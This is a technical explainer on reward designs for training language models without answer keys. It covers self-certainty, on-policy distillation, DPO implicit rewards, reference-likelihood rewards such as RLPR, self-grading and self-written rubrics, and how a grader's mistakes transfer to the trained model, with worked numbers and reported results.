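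For all four rewards in the paper's runs, training at a sampling temperature of 1.2 ended with lower accuracy than training at 0.8. These results do not support the paper's recommendation of a high sampling temperature.

Another option is to switch to real tests before the collapse. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 more steps with test results brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as using tests from the start. Switching early saved some test-writing but did not produce a better model. Switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%, because by then the sampled responses were so alike that reinforcement learning had few differences to learn from.

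### A teacher's score for every token

On-policy distillation needs no answer key either, but it adds a second model. The student writes a path, the teacher reads it, and each token gets the reward

$$r_i = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})$$

"On-policy" means that the model being trained writes the training text. Suppose a student beginning the egg problem writes "add" with probability 0.8 and "subtract" with probability 0.2, while the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The reward is $\log 0.1 - \log 0.8 = -2.08$ if the student writes "add" and $\log 0.9 - \log 0.2 = +1.50$ if it writes "subtract", so training moves probability from "add" to "subtract".

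The average reward at this position, taken over the student's own choices, is −1.36. This average is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, so it is at most zero, and equals zero only when the two distributions match.

Subtracting the student's log-probability guards against the kind of collapse that certainty rewards cause. Suppose the teacher gives two good wordings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reward were only the teacher's log-probability, a student that always wrote the likelier wording would average −0.51, and one that matched the teacher would average −0.67. Training would therefore remove the less likely wording. With the subtraction, the student that always writes the likelier wording still averages −0.51, but the one that matches the teacher averages 0.

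A correctness reward is one number for a whole path, but a teacher scores every token, so a path of 5,000 tokens gets 5,000 numbers, which can show where it went wrong. In the egg example, the large negative reward falls on the word "add", and later steps that follow consistently from it may get rewards near zero.

The reward measures agreement with the teacher, though, and the teacher can be wrong. If the teacher gives an incorrect step a probability of 0.7, a student with a perfect score does too. The student also gets rewards only for tokens it writes. If it gave "subtract" a probability of 0.001, it would write that token about once in a thousand samples.

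The choice of teacher may matter less in on-policy distillation than when a student imitates finished solutions. In the imitation experiments, the strongest model was often not the best teacher, partly because its text was so unlike the student's. The student writes its own text in on-policy distillation, so those rankings of teachers may not apply.

### Log-probability ratios as reward models

A difference between two models' log-probabilities can also represent people's preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The trained model $\pi$ then defines a reward through its ratio to the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

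$$r(x, z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}$$

Researchers call this an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model starts from the same language model but adds a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the response into a number. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from six language models on the same preference data.

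The explicit models were usually better at picking the preferred response when the researchers had paraphrased or translated the responses. The implicit models did as well or better on maths and code, which differed from the training data in subject. Log-probability ratios are therefore weak mainly when familiar content is worded differently, rather than on everything outside their training data.

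This happens because, under the formula, raising a response's implicit reward means raising the probability of its exact tokens, and the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1. Suppose "She makes 18 dollars" and "Her income is $18" each start with a probability of 0.2. If training raises the first to 0.4 and lowers the second to 0.15, their rewards with $\beta = 1$ become +0.69 and −0.29, although they mean the same thing. An explicit reward model computes its reward from internal representations, which can be similar for two sentences with the same meaning.

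Another possible explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are hard to find but easy to check. On new networks, the implicit model distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. However, the implicit model could not generate any valid cycles.

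The researchers also examined reward models whose reward is the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. This is a trained form of P(True). Their main conclusions about explicit reward models also held for it, so a trained P(True) score is likely to be more reliable under rewording than a trained likelihood ratio.

### The likelihood of a known answer

When a reference answer exists but no simple program can tell whether a free-form answer matches it, the model can score its reasoning by how likely that reasoning makes the reference answer. The model samples reasoning $r$, then computes the probabilities of the tokens in the reference answer $y^*$, placed after $r$, in one forward pass.

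A method called VeriFree uses the product of these probabilities. The product equals the average score the model would get if it sampled many answers after that reasoning and earned 1 for each exact match, so it rewards the same thing as a correctness check but with less noise. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the mean instead, because one unlikely token can dominate a product. Their example is a three-token answer whose first token has a probability of either 0.01 or 0.05:

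| Reward | Probabilities 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | Probabilities 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Mean | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log of the product | −5.07 | −3.46 |

The product changes fivefold and the mean barely moves. RLPR also subtracts the mean probability $m_0$ that the reference has without any reasoning, so that an easily guessed answer earns little:

$$\text{reward} = \text{clip}(m - m_0,\ 0,\ 1)$$

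The reward is 0.25 if the reasoning raises the mean from 0.30 to 0.55, and 0 if the reasoning lowers it. RLPR also drops questions whose sampled paths all get similar rewards.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, which raised its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%. Training the same model with rule-based answer checking gave 52.6%, and a method with a separately trained checking model gave 52.0%. VeriFree gave 49.4%, but it used its own prompt and an additional training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the formula.

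In an ablation, the researchers replaced the mean with the product and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths questions. Both results are below the untrained model's scores of 41.4% and 37.6%. Leaving out the subtraction lowered accuracy by only 2.7 and 2.4 points.

### When the reasoning disappears

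*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards with the log-probability of the reference answer, using two 3-billion-parameter models. The next table shows results on MATH, with answers generated greedily or sampled at temperature 1. Perplexity is for the reference answer, and lower is better.

| Reward | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, perplexity | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, perplexity |
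|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 |
| Probability (product) | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 |
| Mean probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 |

All four rewards give nearly the same accuracy with greedy decoding, but when answers are sampled, the log-probability reward gives accuracy 7 to 11 points lower than the correctness reward. The logarithm heavily penalises assigning the right answer a very low probability. Raising that probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to the log reward but only 0.0099 to the product reward. A model trained on the log reward therefore spreads its probability over several plausible answers, which improves perplexity but makes a single sampled answer less reliable. This matters for anyone who plans to sample many paths and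 vote.

The product reward failed on long answers. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.4, the product is about $10^{-80}$, and realistic differences between paths are too small to give a usable signal. The log-probability, by contrast, rises from −183 to −178 if the reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.41. On mathematical proofs, training Qwen on the product left perplexity at its starting value of 3.27, while training on log-probability lowered it to 2.77.

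Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability rewards are the only ones that work in every setting they tried. The results for long answers weaken this claim. Mean-probability rewards gave a perplexity within 0.03 of that from log-probability rewards in all four long-answer experiments. Log-probability rewards also succeeded there by almost eliminating the reasoning, which shrank from 226 tokens to 5 for Qwen and from 474 to 9 for Llama on the proofs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, with no reasoning, gave the same perplexity.

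The training rule makes this shortcut available. Its gradient for a question $x$ has two parts:

$$\log p(y^* \mid x, r)\,\nabla \log p(r \mid x) \;+\; \nabla \log p(y^* \mid x, r)$$

The left part favours reasoning that makes the reference more likely. The right part trains the model to write the reference directly, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and works even if the reasoning is empty. Before training, longer reasoning also tended to come with a lower log-probability for the reference, so the left part also favoured short reasoning. On short maths answers, the reasoning got shorter early in training and then grew back.

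A stronger penalty for diverging from the original model, or a penalty for short reasoning, kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. Training the model beforehand to write answers after reasoning kept the length stable, but the results only matched those of ordinary fine-tuning. In an earlier study, training with a related reward beat fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training. Too little compute may therefore partly explain the collapse.

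### Training on the model's own verdict

Training on the likelihood of a reference answer cannot reward confident mistakes the way training on certainty alone can, because the reference determines what counts as right. Self-grades don't use a reference answer. Yuan and colleagues tested them as a training signal, scoring each response by the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 32 responses to each of 15,000 science questions. The researchers then either fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring response to each question or applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The table gives average accuracy on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

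| Score for choosing responses | Fine-tuning on the best | DPO on best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| INF-ORM reward model, 70 billion parameters | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen maths reward model, 72 billion parameters | 42.0 | 39.7 |
| Majority vote | 41.9 | 39.7 |
| Self-score | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| Self-score, dropping cases where even the best response scores below zero | 42.5 | 43.7 |

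The model's own grades did as well as those of reward models about nine times its size. With DPO, the filtered self-score was only 1.5 points higher than INF-ORM on GPQA Diamond, or three of its 198 questions, and it was lower on MMLU-Pro. The Qwen reward model was built for mathematics, so it is a weak comparison on science questions.

This experiment also avoided the conditions under which certainty rewards collapsed. The starting model graded a fixed set of responses once, before training, so training could not reward new responses that exploited the grader's errors.

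### Inflated grades and self-written rubrics

A single verdict is a poor fit for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where a response can be good in some ways and bad in others. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, have one model do everything. It reads a document, writes a question about it, answers the question 32 times, writes a rubric of up to five criteria and marks each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and mark $s_k$, the answer's grade is

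$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

DPO then trains the model on the answers with the highest and lowest grades. On medical questions, this raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 26.7 to 29.6 and its instruction-trained version's from 40.4 to 41.1. Creative writing scores rose by two to three points.

To check Qwen's grades, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write its own rubrics for the same medical questions and grade the same answers. The answers that Qwen graded highest averaged 1.79 out of 2 from Qwen and 1.04 from GPT-4o-mini. Those it graded lowest averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Compared with GPT-4o-mini's grades, Qwen's exaggerated the difference between the two groups about threefold.

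Some of this inflation would occur with any noisy grader, since the highest of many grades is often too high by chance and the lowest too low. Differences between the two sets of rubrics could also contribute. But Qwen's grades were also higher over the whole set. It gave most questions an average grade above 1, while GPT-4o-mini gave most an average below 1.

Inflation does limited harm when training uses only the order of the grades. Qwen's and GPT-4o-mini's rankings of all the answers to a question had a correlation of just 0.34, but for the pairs Qwen chose for training, GPT-4o-mini ranked Qwen's preferred answer at least as high as the other 85% of the time. The figure was 82% when Qwen wrote the rubric without consulting the source document. Huang and colleagues also removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 words, to keep DPO from simply teaching the model to write longer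 or shorter answers.

Another method uses an answer key to decide which self-written criteria to trust. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, keep a criterion only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with correctness among the paths to that question. A separate, frozen model decides which paths meet it. Adding a reward for meeting the kept criteria to the usual correctness reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 34.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 and from 46.6% to 48.8% on GPQA Diamond. A 4-billion-parameter model did not improve on AIME 2024.

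The experiment also shows how a fixed rubric becomes too easy for a model as it trains. When Sheng and colleagues did not reward the model for writing useful criteria, its reasoning met the criteria more and more easily, but the criteria distinguished good paths from bad ones no better than before. When they did reward useful criteria, the criteria became harder to satisfy and more closely related to correctness.

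### What a model inherits from its grader's mistakes

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to find out which of a grader's mistakes on the training questions carry over to the trained model's answers on different questions. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters either answered short factual questions without written reasoning or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know". The main graders were other language models of similar size, which estimated the probability that an answer was correct.

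A grader's mistake about a single answer mostly affected only that question. A model learned to repeat a wrong answer that its grader had accepted, but only 9% of this effect appeared on new questions. Little of the graders' knowledge transferred either. Even training with the answer key or with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions.

Graders' mistakes about a whole type of question did carry over to the trained models. At its default threshold, one grader accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the trained models never learned to say "I don't know". The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the grader accepted 35%. It then rejected some correct answers despite giving them a high probability, such as "Rome" for the Roman Republic (0.96).

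The training questions included twelve capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly, and the strict grader rejected eleven of them. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the held-out questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

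To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. With a more lenient grader, Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when they accepted all twelve answers and 90% when they rejected all twelve. A majority vote of five graders did not solve the problem, because the graders were uncertain about the same answers.

| Grader | Former-state capitals refused by Qwen | Refused by Llama |
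|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Similar-sized model, accepting 50% of answers | 15% | 88% |
| Similar-sized model, accepting 35% of answers | 82% | 98% |
| The untrained model's own vote | 9% | 11% |

The grader in the last row uses agreement among the model's own answers instead of judging correctness. Before training, the model answers each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agree, that answer is rewarded during training. Otherwise, only "I don't know" is rewarded. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, the score on new questions was within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of the score from training with the answer key. None of its 18 runs collapsed. The votes are fixed before training starts, so the model cannot raise its reward by becoming more certain, as it can with Intuitor.

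The method fell 3.4 points short of the answer key in one of the six combinations, Qwen on a trivia dataset. Qwen was overconfident there, and its answers were right half the time only when about 29 of 32 samples agreed. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 closed the gap, but choosing that number requires a small set of questions with known answers.
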